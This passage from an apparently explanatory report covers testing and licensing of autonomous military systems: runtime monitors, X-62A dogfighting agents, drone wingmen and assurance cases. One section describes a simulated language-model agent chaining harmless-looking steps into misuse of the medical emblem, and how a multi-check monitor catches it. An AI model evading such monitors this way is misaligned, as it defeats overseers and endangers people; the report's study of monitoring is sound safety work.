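The saving also depends on the main controller and the monitor failing independently. The Patriot stations did not fail independently because they shared radar and software. According to *GURU*, nuclear plants usually guard against shared software faults by building each copy differently. The truck's monitor would also need its own sensor, because a monitor that uses the learned driver's camera will miss the same people the driver misses.

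A monitor that keeps a vehicle safe can also prevent it from completing its mission. Suppose the truck's monitor stops it whenever the learned driver makes a dangerous choice, on average once every 5 kilometres, and each stop lasts until a person arrives. The chance of completing the 30-kilometre route without a stop is then e⁻⁶, or about one in 400. If the driver needs a stop only every 100 kilometres on average, the chance is 74 per cent. The monitor might have a perfect safety record in both cases. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing methods concentrate on vehicle safety, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle enough of its budget to reach the remaining checkpoints and stay out of restricted areas.

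The monitor also needs test results. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a way to use evidence from design and testing while the system runs. Tests identify the failures to watch for and the thresholds at which to switch, and proofs provide the limits to enforce.

The Department of Defense recommends placing a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy during trials, so that testers can try riskier scenarios without losing the vehicle. It warns that engineers must define a safety boundary in many dimensions and check it in real time, which is a significant challenge, and that the wrapper itself needs verification and validation.

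### Faulty sensors, false alarms and conflicting monitors

A monitor with a bad sensor can cause the accident it was built to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that leads Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To guard against this, the F-16 runs separate checks on its hardware and software, and Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. Such checks typically look for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range, but they may not catch a wrong value that is plausible. For example, Watchkeeper's altimeters read half a metre over cloud, a reasonable height for an aircraft that is landing.

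Switching the monitor off when it detects a fault is safe only if the main controller can manage without the monitor. An F-16 without Auto GCAS still has a trained pilot, and the air force trusted such pilots to fly before the system existed. A truck driven by a learned controller that was never verified should stop when its monitor fails, so every sensor fault would strand the truck.

False alarms are hard to avoid because a monitor makes so many checks. One that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the monitor would take control unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the switch acts, but each extra check delays it by a tenth of a second, during which an aircraft descending at 125 metres per second loses 12.5 metres of height.

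A vehicle may also need several monitors, which can conflict even if each is correct on its own. For example, a ground monitor may command a climb while an air-collision monitor commands a descent. With five monitors, there are 26 combinations in which two or more are active together, and proving each monitor correct separately covers none of them. One solution is a single system that accounts for all the limits at once. The air force and Lockheed Martin built one for ground and air collisions, which rejects any maneuver that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such integration greatly increases cost and time.

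The alternative is to keep the monitors separate and rank them. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, an experimental design, deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. It might pull an aircraft away from the ground even if that means crossing a no-fly boundary. That is probably the right choice over a training range, but near a hostile border it might get the aircraft shot down. The ranking therefore depends on the mission, and testers have to validate it with the people who will fly there.

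### Decisions without a safe state

A diving jet has an obvious safe state, which is level flight above the terrain. The truck can usually stop safely, but not on a road under fire. Engineers may be unable to name a safe state for the decision to release a weapon. Holding fire would have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down, but it would have left the troops below unprotected if the target had been a real missile. A monitor that always held fire when in doubt would reduce the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft but increase the risk of letting a missile through.

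The first proof also needs a set of allowed states defined by something sensors can measure, such as height above ground. Sensors cannot measure hostility. And once a bomb has left the aircraft, there is usually no backup manoeuvre to bring it back. A monitor can still enforce limits that do not depend on judging hostility, such as blocking a release outside a given area, after a given time or without a recorded authorisation. Engineers could prove that the monitor enforces these limits correctly, but the choice of target within them would remain unverified.

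Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tried monitoring compliance with rules of this more legal kind. They simulated language-model agents that organise casualty evacuation and supply for a military staff. In one example, an agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list so that its free text mentions ammunition. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they result in misuse of the medical emblem when the aircraft crosses the line.

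The monitor therefore checks location, the order of past events and the meaning of the text, and evaluates each action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it. In the simulations, the three checks together stopped every attack, with no false alarms observed. Using only one or two of them let a substantial share of attacks through. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor cannot establish intent, which the more serious offence of perfidy requires, and that its protection fails if an agent has tools the monitor does not cover or if someone forges the evidence. About four in five of the missions it interrupted still reached an outcome within the rules. In the others, the monitor prevented the violation but did not find another way to complete the task, which in an urgent evacuation could mean that a casualty does not reach hospital in time.

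## The X-62A and drone wingmen: learned pilots in real aircraft

Singletary and colleagues tested their safety filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it at Edwards Air Force Base in California and can program it to handle like other aircraft. Learned programs called agents have also flown it since December 2022. In September 2023 an agent flew it in mock dogfights, or close-range air battles, against an F-16 with a human pilot. The air force is applying the lessons to drone wingmen, which fly alongside crewed fighters and have nobody on board to take over.

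### How the agents learned to dogfight

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. DARPA started with a contest in simulation, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which also built RAPT, made the simulator and ran the contest for eight teams. In August 2020 the winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset by five fights to none.

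The laboratory trained its best practice opponent for the teams by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher rewards. The program trained against frozen copies of its earlier versions. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the laboratory added a copy to the pool of opponents and continued training.

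Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how Lockheed Martin trained the runner-up. Fifty times per simulated second, this agent received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and set its own rudder, throttle and other controls. It damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet:

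damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

An untrained agent would almost never get an opponent into that cone by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from. The engineers therefore added smaller rewards, such as one for pointing closer to the opponent, and penalties for flying too low. They trained three networks: one to get behind the opponent, one to take risky close shots and one to shoot more cautiously. A fourth network chose among the three ten times a second. Training began against easy, scripted opponents and moved to harder ones once the agent won more than half its fights. Each of the three fighting networks took up to a month to reach its best performance.

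### Why the simulated winner could not simply fly

Heron's agent owed much of its success to accurate gun attacks from the front. The scoring rule made such attacks attractive. If two aircraft close head-on at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, they cross the scoring zone in

2,500 / 1,760 ≈ 1.4 seconds.

An agent that keeps its nose on the opponent throughout inflicts about 0.7 units of damage and then has less than 0.3 seconds to avoid a collision. But a fight in the simulator ended only when time ran out or one aircraft lost all its health, through gunfire or by dropping below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues do not list a collision as an ending, and the rewards for their two shooting networks included no penalty for flying too close.

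Human pilots practise under training rules that keep their aircraft apart. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agent that won in the simulator had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. An agent trained to follow them might have won fewer fights, so the 5–0 result is weak evidence of how a version fit to fly would have performed.

The simulator also gave agents "perfect state information," which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge was one of the contest's unrealistic features. An agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, even when a real pilot might have lost sight of it behind a wing or against the sun.

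Another difficulty came from the computers themselves. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on two types of graphics processor, and found that the outputs differed by about one part in a million. Fifty commands a second compounded the difference until some wins became losses. They reduced the problem by cutting each control command to two decimal places. Even so, two processors will occasionally fall on opposite sides of a cut. With four controls and 15,000 time steps in a five-minute fight, a difference of 0.000001 would do this about

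60,000 × 0.000001 / 0.01 = 6 times,

if the commands are spread evenly. A new processor can therefore change an agent's behaviour even if nobody retrains it, and testers need to use the hardware that the aircraft will carry.

### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

After the contest, Johns Hopkins APL added missiles, two-against-one fights, and safety considerations to the simulator. DARPA planned to fly the agents on small drones before full-size jets. It later skipped the drones and went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

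In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The aircraft was really flying, but it could not collide with opponents that existed only in software. The Aviationist (2026) reports 12 flights that month, shared between the programme and an air force project on longer-range combat. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that an agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours.

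Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said after these flights that the team had met no major problems but had seen "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He still described gaps between simulated and real tests in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Neither account gives the size or cause of the differences, so outsiders cannot judge how well the simulator would predict the next test. The cause matters because an aircraft that turns slightly more slowly than it does in simulation needs a different fix from one whose commands arrive late.

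The team introduced the crewed F-16 in September 2023. They started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes. This order probably limited the danger from an agent's mistakes. A human attacking from behind can keep a safe distance from a defending agent, but an attacking agent controls much of that distance itself. In a nose-to-nose pass, the two aircraft approach at their combined speed.

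Most of the official figures come from Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The figure for training rules comes from a DARPA video quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

| Measure | Published result |
|---|---|
| Flights, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 |
| Lines of flight-critical software changed | More than 100,000 |
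| Closest approach | 2,000 feet (610 metres), at 1,200 miles per hour |
| Times a safety pilot switched off the agent in the dogfights | 0 |
| Violations of the training rules | 0 |
| Winner of the dogfights | Not disclosed |

### The layers around the agent

An agent on the X-62A cannot send commands directly to the control surfaces. Johns Hopkins APL built a software layer that connects each team's agent to the aircraft, simulates weapons, contains the training rules and safety protocols, and shows the pilots and ground team what is happening. The agent's commands then go to a protected part of the flight-control system, which treats them like inputs to a simulated aircraft.

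The "safety trips" come next. They are an older and simpler runtime assurance system that engineers proved in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one of them, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, who is the final backup. TWZ reports that the trips also guard against collisions with the ground or other aircraft.

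Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that a trip can be disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve. The handoff is better than the one the Watchkeeper crews had because the system steadies the aircraft before the pilot takes over, but pilots have to learn not to interrupt a recovery that looks too slow.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the September dogfights, and either could disconnect the agent alone. The aircraft were probably closing at 1,200 miles per hour, which would have left about 1.1 seconds before a collision from 2,000 feet apart on a direct course. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed an average of 2.7 seconds. A trained pilot who expects trouble would be faster, but could not safely wait until the last second to judge the agent. Preventing a collision therefore had to depend mainly on the planned separation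 and the automatic limits.

With these layers in place, Gray classed every flight test as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. That rating does not indicate how risky the agent would be without these protections.

### What no takeovers can show

The official claim of no takeovers covers only the dogfights, although readers could take it to cover all 21 flights. Nobody has published how many of those flights included a dogfight. The claim also covers only pilots' use of the safety switch, so it doesn't show how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent.

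For so few flights, the exact form of the 3/*n* rule is more accurate. After *n* flights without a takeover, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of flights that need one is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Flights without a takeover | Takeovers could still be needed on up to |
|---|---|
| 21, if the claim covered the whole campaign | 13% of flights |
| 5, as an example for the dogfights | 45% of flights |
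| 3, as an example for one software version | 63% of flights |

The last row matters because the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count.

Even five clean flights would be useful evidence that an agent is not very bad. If agents needed a takeover on half of all flights, the chance of five in a row without one would be 1 in 32. The campaign also achieved its stated purpose, which Hefron described as showing that the team could test such agents safely. That required a good build-up and reliable protections as well as a competent agent, and the takeover count doesn't show how much each contributed.

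The X-62A's flights also covered a narrow range of conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an air force test pilot, lists what they left out: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air combat. The pilot of the opposing F-16 followed a test plan and had good reason to avoid a collision. An enemy pilot might fly straight at the X-62A to find out whether it always turns away.

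### Measuring whether pilots trust an agent

DARPA wanted pilots to let an agent handle the dogfight while they managed the wider battle. It therefore needed to know whether pilots would trust the agent enough to look away, and whether they would notice when it needed help.

In the early experiments, a test pilot sat in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer while another pilot in the cockpit played the part of the agent. Sensors measured the test pilot's physical responses. Using a human stand-in let researchers start before they had an agent that could fly a jet. But a person imitating an agent makes human mistakes, which another pilot may recognise more easily than a program's mistakes.

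DARPA held a larger trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned further flights in the X-62A. Its announcement describes the experiments' design but gives no results. Physical measurements of pilots are also hard to interpret, since a racing heart could mean that the pilot distrusts the agent or only that the aircraft is turning hard.

Counting takeovers is more direct, but the total doesn't show whether pilots took over in the right fights. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of 100 fights and its pilot takes over in 10. If the pilot chose his 10 fights at random, he would catch only one of the mistakes on average, even though the totals match. Researchers would have to vary the agent's quality without telling pilots, then check whether the pilots took over in the fights where it made dangerous mistakes.

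Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that in this programme, trust meant that the agent achieved the aims of a dogfight while complying with flying norms. By that definition, testers can measure trust from the agent's behaviour alone. But an agent might follow every rule and still surprise its pilot so often that he had to watch it constantly.

In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it. Johns Hopkins APL presents the flight as evidence of increasing trust. One senior official was confident enough to ride, after weeks of preparation and with the aircraft's protections in place, but the flight did not test whether a fighter pilot would rely on an agent to the right degree.

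### Newer agents and real sensors, 2026

Tests now include some of the missing conditions. The Aviationist reports that Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin developed an agent to evade missiles. The students defined the scenario, tried the agent in an F-16 simulator and flew it in the X-62A at more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin says that it trained the agent in hours on billions of simulated missions, and that engineers could correct it and send a new version to the aircraft within hours.

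The company also claims "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that the agent behaved in flight much as it had in simulation. It has not published a measure of how closely the two matched, and The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the team repeated the cycle of flying and retraining or completed it only once. More usefully for testers, the students assessed monitors that compare an agent's behaviour in flight and in simulation. Such a monitor could show where the simulator is wrong, even when the flight goes well.

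Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school also flew an agent with an infrared search-and-track pod in April 2026. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights, with the agent using information from an operational sensor. This removed a large simplification, since a sensor can lose its target or measure the target's position inaccurately. The release calls the intercepts successful but doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

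### How drone wingmen separate flying from fighting

The air force calls its drone wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Two of them, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, are jets that can carry air-to-air missiles.

Their designers separate flight-critical software from mission software. The flight-critical software keeps the drone in the air by moving the control surfaces, managing the engine and holding the commanded course. The mission software chooses the course, searches an area or positions the drone for a shot. The two exchange messages in an agreed format, so the air force can in principle replace one company's mission software with another's without rewriting the flight-critical software.

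The X-62A has tested a similar arrangement. It flew with an agent from an outside supplier in April 2026, according to a U.S. Air Force caption (2026). The same tests covered safety rules that keep an autonomous vehicle within limits set by its users.

Certification is one reason for the separation. Valpiani said in the DARPA video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. If conventional software does the flying and rejects dangerous commands, a learned program can direct the mission without having to meet the same standard.

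The table shows what testers would need to repeat after an update if the separation works as intended.

| Update | Evidence that may still apply | New tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mission software | How the drone handles, and whether it rejects commands outside its limits | Its decisions, its behaviour near other aircraft, and whether pilots can predict it |
| Flight-critical software | How the mission software decides when the drone responds as before | Handling at every weight, balance and speed, then the mission software on top |
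| Messages or limits between the two | How each works alone | Both together, including delayed, missing and contradictory messages |
| The pilot's controls or display | How the drone works without a pilot | Handoffs, with pilots who have not practised on the new version |

The separation is less complete in the air. When the mission software fires a missile, the drone loses more than 150 kilograms and its balance shifts. The autopilot has to allow for this, so a mission software update that changes only the timing of launches can expose the flight software to conditions that testers have not tried, such as a launch in a hard turn with little fuel.

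A pilot directs such a drone by giving it tasks. The Aviationist reports that the drone taxis, takes off, patrols between set points, returns and lands by itself. A video from Anduril shows staff in a control room assigning these tasks to a YFQ-44A. In combat, a pilot in a nearby fighter could order the drone to patrol an area or engage a target.

This removes most of the manual work but leaves the pilot to notice when the drone has misunderstood. He cannot physically take its controls, and he may be flying his own aircraft and watching for missiles when it needs a decision. Even before the drone requests anything, a pilot in combat may be busy more than 70 per cent of the time, the level at which Cummings and Guerlain's operators began to perform worse.

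### The wingmen's test record to December 2026

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026 one crashed shortly after take-off, injuring no one. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president says in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. Flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes.

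If the manufacturer's explanation is right, the crash began in the flight-critical software, which is supposed to keep the drone safe when the mission software makes a mistake. A monitor on the mission software would not have helped, because its backup manoeuvre would have relied on the same autopilot. Testers could have looked for such a fault by giving the autopilot wrong values for weight and balance on the ground, or by simulating take-offs at extreme weights and balances. The public accounts do not explain why earlier tests missed it.

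By September 2026 the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed US Air Force fighters, but *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) describes real teaming trials as still ahead. Formation flights test whether the aircraft can share airspace, while teaming trials would have to test whether a pilot can direct the drone, understand what it is doing and correct it.

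At the start of December, the YFQ-42A became the first of these drones to fire an air-to-air missile from an internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). It fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only in software. Such a launch can show that the bay opens, the missile separates cleanly and the drone stays under control, but not whether the drone would have found a real aircraft or told a friendly one from an enemy.

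Less is public about the YFQ-44A. The Aviationist mentions a flight with an inert AIM-120, which lets engineers check how the drone handles with the missile's weight and drag before anyone fires one. Outsiders cannot estimate a failure rate for either company's drone because no counts of flights, disconnections or failed tasks are public.

### Retraining quickly without starting again

Developers consider quick retraining a main advantage of learned pilots. During the 2023 tests, engineers uploaded software changes while the X-62A waited to take off. They could also switch between versions of an agent in flight between fights. If an enemy finds a weakness, an air force that takes two years to approve a fix may lose many drones in the meantime.

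The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) supports much of this case. Its committee is certain that learned systems in service will meet conditions missing from their training, and concludes that the air force cannot use them safely without continual monitoring and retraining. An old version with a long test record may be more dangerous than a new one if the war has changed since the tests.

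Retraining an agent to beat new opponents could make it worse against earlier ones. Pope and colleagues found that their cautious shooting network did better against aggressive opponents than defensive ones, while their riskier network did slightly better against defensive opponents. No single network was best against everyone. These results give reason to doubt that retraining only makes an agent better, as Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, has suggested. Tseng, whose company was one of those whose agents flew the X-62A, told TWZ that its fighter agent won 99.9 per cent of engagements and that this was "the worst that it will ever be".

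Small retests can easily miss such a loss. Suppose a new version repairs one fault but introduces another that appears on one flight in 20. The chance that ten test flights all miss it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Engineers can catch many new faults by rerunning thousands of old scenarios in simulation overnight. But they retrained the agent in much the same simulator, so it may have learned to exploit a simulator error that the rerun will also contain. New test flights are most valuable when the update changes how the drone behaves in conditions the simulator represents badly.

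The air force's usual procedure was not built for this pace. Developmental testers finish their work before operational testers begin, and a failure sends the system back. The National Academies committee found that the boundary between the two stages is unclear for learned systems. It agrees with the Pentagon's operational test office that any substantive update to a mission- or safety-critical system needs operational testing before the update enters service. The committee expects most later versions to need shorter tests, scaled to the size of the change, and would accept a realistic simulation for some of them. But the size of a change is hard to judge, because a few new training examples can change how a network responds to old situations.

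The committee warns that forward bases often lack fast links to a central computing site and may have to retrain and test agents locally. Two squadrons could soon have drones of the same type that behave differently. A pilot who had learned what to expect from one squadron's drones might misjudge the other's, even if both had passed their tests. Retraining can therefore weaken the evidence about the handoff as well as about the agent.

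The X-62A team changed the agents almost daily but kept the safety trips unchanged, which Gray called "hugely important". Tests of those trips remain relevant to each new agent as long as the limits, sensors and aircraft stay the same, though a new agent may reach the limits more often or from a different direction. The same approach can work for the wingmen, but they have no safety pilot, so they have to recover by themselves, using an autopilot that still works after the agent has failed.

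## A proposal to license autonomous systems in stages

The X-62A's engineers changed its agents far faster than anyone could repeat a full test programme, and drone wingmen will pose the same problem with no safety pilot aboard. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses propose approving such systems for one narrow job at a time. They compare this to a driver's licence, which lets its holder drive a car on public roads but not a bus or a motorcycle. A system's licence would specify its missions, its surroundings and how people will use and supervise it. It would certify the system as dependable enough for that purpose, not as dependable beyond all doubt.

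Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, so it may hit trees or power lines. Its first licence would cover light winds over flat terrain. Later licences would cover either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and only the last would allow general use. Testers would therefore have evidence about each difficulty separately before the drone faced both. If the restricted drone is already useful, the armed forces can field it and use its flight records to support the next licence.

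### Supervised work and shadow decisions

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, suggest treating them like medical residents, newly qualified doctors who train in hospitals. A resident starts with low-risk tasks while an experienced doctor supervises. The supervisor also asks what the resident would do in harder cases, and gives the resident more independence as those answers and the resident's work prove sound.

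Porter and colleagues call their version "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding". An autonomous fighter might have software for several jobs but permission only for reconnaissance. On each flight, it would record which targets it would have attacked electronically. If evaluators found these "shadow" decisions good enough, they could allow electronic attacks with a person approving each one, and later relax the supervision.

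Shadow decisions cost little and come from real operations, but they don't affect what happens next. If the software would have turned left but the aircraft flew straight on, the recording cannot show what would have followed the turn. The method is therefore better for testing single judgements, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, than for testing decisions in a dogfight, where each move changes the next.

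Test results also depend on the mix of cases. Porter and colleagues imagine a mine detector that recognises 99 per cent of mined routes and 95 per cent of clear ones. On a test range where half the routes are mined, it looks about 97 per cent accurate. If only one route in 100 is mined, just 17 per cent of the detector's warnings are correct. Evaluators who collect shadow decisions in an exercise full of targets could likewise overestimate how reliable a system's warnings will be where targets are rare.

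### What to record and who decides

Evaluators need to know why a system acted as it did, because a good result may have been luck. They therefore need the same records of its internal steps that engineers need to diagnose a failure.

Porter and colleagues want developers to build the recording equipment into the system from the start. It should store at least the sensor data and the system's actions, and preferably the steps in between. The armed forces also need a secure way to collect and store these records. An enemy who could read them might work out how the system makes decisions, and one who could alter them might corrupt its training. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) adds that a complete record of internal states is generally too complex to understand, while a small selection may not explain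 the decision. Engineers therefore have to find out which measurements they need to explain the system's decisions.

In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) would give the decision to a certifying authority, which might license only particular combinations of people and machines. He notes that US defence bodies for weapon, laser and software safety already work much like certifiers, but with little connection to the rest of development and testing. His briefing *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) allows for separate authorities for safety, cybersecurity, effectiveness and reliability. If four authorities each had a veto and independently refused 10 per cent of sound promotions, together they would block 34 per cent.

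The licensing authority also has to be able to refuse to promote a system to the next stage. After the Patriot accidents, Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support new software even though the crews using it had not reached the required standard. A licensing authority that answered to the programme's managers would face the same pressure each time a system was considered for promotion.

### A small assurance case for the supply truck

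A licence application would rest on assurance cases. The supply truck's first licence might allow it to carry water along one surveyed 30-kilometre road, by day, in dry weather, at up to 20 kilometres an hour, with an operator who watches no other truck. Halving the top speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. The main claim would be that, under the licence's conditions, the truck hits a person on fewer than one mission in 10,000.

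Engineers break the claim into smaller ones that they can support separately. The Department of Defense also tells them to look for "defeaters", doubts that could undermine a claim, and to answer each one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Repeat the tests after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises people in time | Simulated encounters, then live trials with dummies | People who kneel, hide or wear camouflage | Retraining or a new camera |
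| The truck brakes for every person the detector reports | Proof of the braking logic, then braking trials | Less grip than the proof assumes | Changes to the logic, brakes or load |
| A separate monitor stops the truck if the detector misses someone | Proof of the monitor's logic, then live trials with the detector switched off | Dust that blinds both sensors | Changes to the monitor or its scanner |
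| The truck stops if it leaves its licensed conditions | Bench tests with false positions and simulated rain | An enemy who falsifies satellite navigation | A new map, receiver or rain sensor |
| The operator can take over when asked | Unannounced handoffs with the unit's own operators | Attention after months without trouble | A new display, new operators or changed driving behaviour |

The argument has to explain how the evidence adds up to the claim. Suppose a person steps into the truck's path on one mission in ten, and the detector and the monitor each miss one person in 100. If they fail independently, the truck hits someone on

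0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 missions,

which meets the claim easily. But if dust blinds both sensors, so that the monitor misses half of the people the detector misses, the rate is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 in 2,000 missions,

five times too high. The engineers can fit a sensor that works in dust, or the authority can narrow the licence so that the truck never follows close behind another vehicle.

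Tate and colleagues point out in the technical appendices to their framework that a proof's preconditions translate naturally into restrictions on the mission or environment, which can then become conditions of the licence. If the braking proof assumes a dry road, the licence has to limit use to dry roads.

For the detector, engineers could follow the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which provides template arguments and a process for producing the evidence during development. The process has six stages, running from safety requirements through data and training to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*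 (2023), AMLAS covers components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. That fits the truck's detector but not the X-62A's dogfighting agents, which learned by trial and error.

York's companion guidance, SACE, covers the whole vehicle in its surroundings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method for systems in "complex but known" domains. A surveyed road by day comes close to that description, but not if an enemy is watching it, because the enemy can change the road after the engineers finish their analysis.

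### A promotion after 300 missions

The truck now completes 300 supervised missions without a failure, and its unit asks for permission to drive at night with one operator for every four trucks. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent per mission. That is a hundred times higher than the rate in the safety claim, so the missions cannot confirm the claim by themselves. They can reveal a gross error in the assurance case, but support for the claimed rate still depends on the other evidence. Even the 1 per cent bound may be wrong, for three reasons.

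**Operators may have corrected errors before the errors counted as failures.** Suppose the records show that operators took control 12 times. If all 12 missions would have failed without intervention, the system's failure rate would be 4 per cent, with an upper bound of about 6 per cent. Engineers can replay the 12 cases in simulation without the operator's action. If four of them end in a collision, the upper bound falls to about 3 per cent.

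Counting how often a person takes over from an autonomous system is a poor substitute for replaying the takeovers. Developers of self-driving cars in California report these counts, but the consultancy NCC Group relays the criticism that they are almost meaningless because they depend on how hard a company tests and what it counts as critical. Software that handles errors can also hide them from testers. Tate and colleagues describe a Boeing 787 fault involving a routine that handled misaligned transponder messages. Nobody monitored the routine during testing, so developers did not know how often the messages were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

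**The next task differs.** If only six of the 300 missions ended after dusk, the upper bound for driving in the dark is

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39 per cent.

The daytime missions can increase confidence, but only up to a limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a vehicle with 200 clean runs in a new setting. With no runs from the old setting, assessors can be 84.4 per cent confident that the vehicle meets its target. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9 per cent, even though difficult scenarios are rarer in the new setting. The limit depends partly on how sure the assessors were, before the runs, that the new setting was no worse than the old one.

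If engineers retrained the detector after mission 260, only 40 missions tested the current version. Those 40 alone give an upper bound of about 7 per cent.

The 300 trips are also far from independent, because they all followed one road in one dry month. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an unbroken run of successes could come from faultless software or from tests that all give the same result, and that assessors cannot tell which by extending the run.

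A careful authority would therefore refuse the request as it stands. It could allow night driving with one operator per truck, or four trucks per operator by day, and keep the new records separate from the old ones. Granting both at once would skip the step that Tate and colleagues put between the drone's first and last licences.

If the unit only wants more trucks on the same daytime road, the authority can expand the licence gradually. Assume that every failure rate was equally likely before the trials. After *n* clean missions, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

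(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 300 clean missions, this gives a 91 per cent chance that the next 30 will also be clean, but only a 9 per cent chance that the next 3,000 will be. The authority could license 30 missions, review the results and then license more. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls a related method "confidence bootstrapping", in which early deployments are kept small to limit the risk while evidence accumulates.

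Civil aviation can be seen in the same way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million. Those tests cannot support a prediction for the aircraft's whole service life, but they need only support confidence in a small fleet for about six months. The fleet's record over that period then supports confidence in the next six months.

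### Which evidence survives an update

The last column of the truck's assurance case is a starting point for deciding what to recheck after an update. It lists the parts and conditions each piece of evidence depends on, and the evidence remains valid if the update changes none of them. For example, retraining the detector does not affect the proof of the braking logic, but it may change how the truck approaches people, and therefore what its operator expects.

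This works only if engineers know what an update can affect. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, like the separation of flight-critical and mission software in drone wingmen. Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to a formally verified system may invalidate its proofs unless engineers repeat the formal verification. Porter and colleagues caution against assuming that a new module leaves existing functions intact, and saw no clear way to recheck those functions robustly, cheaply and quickly.

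A simple calculation shows why a long record with the old version helps less than it seems to. Let φ be the assessors' confidence that an update did no harm, and suppose that a harmful update would cause failures on a share *r* of missions. After *m* clean missions with the new version, their confidence is

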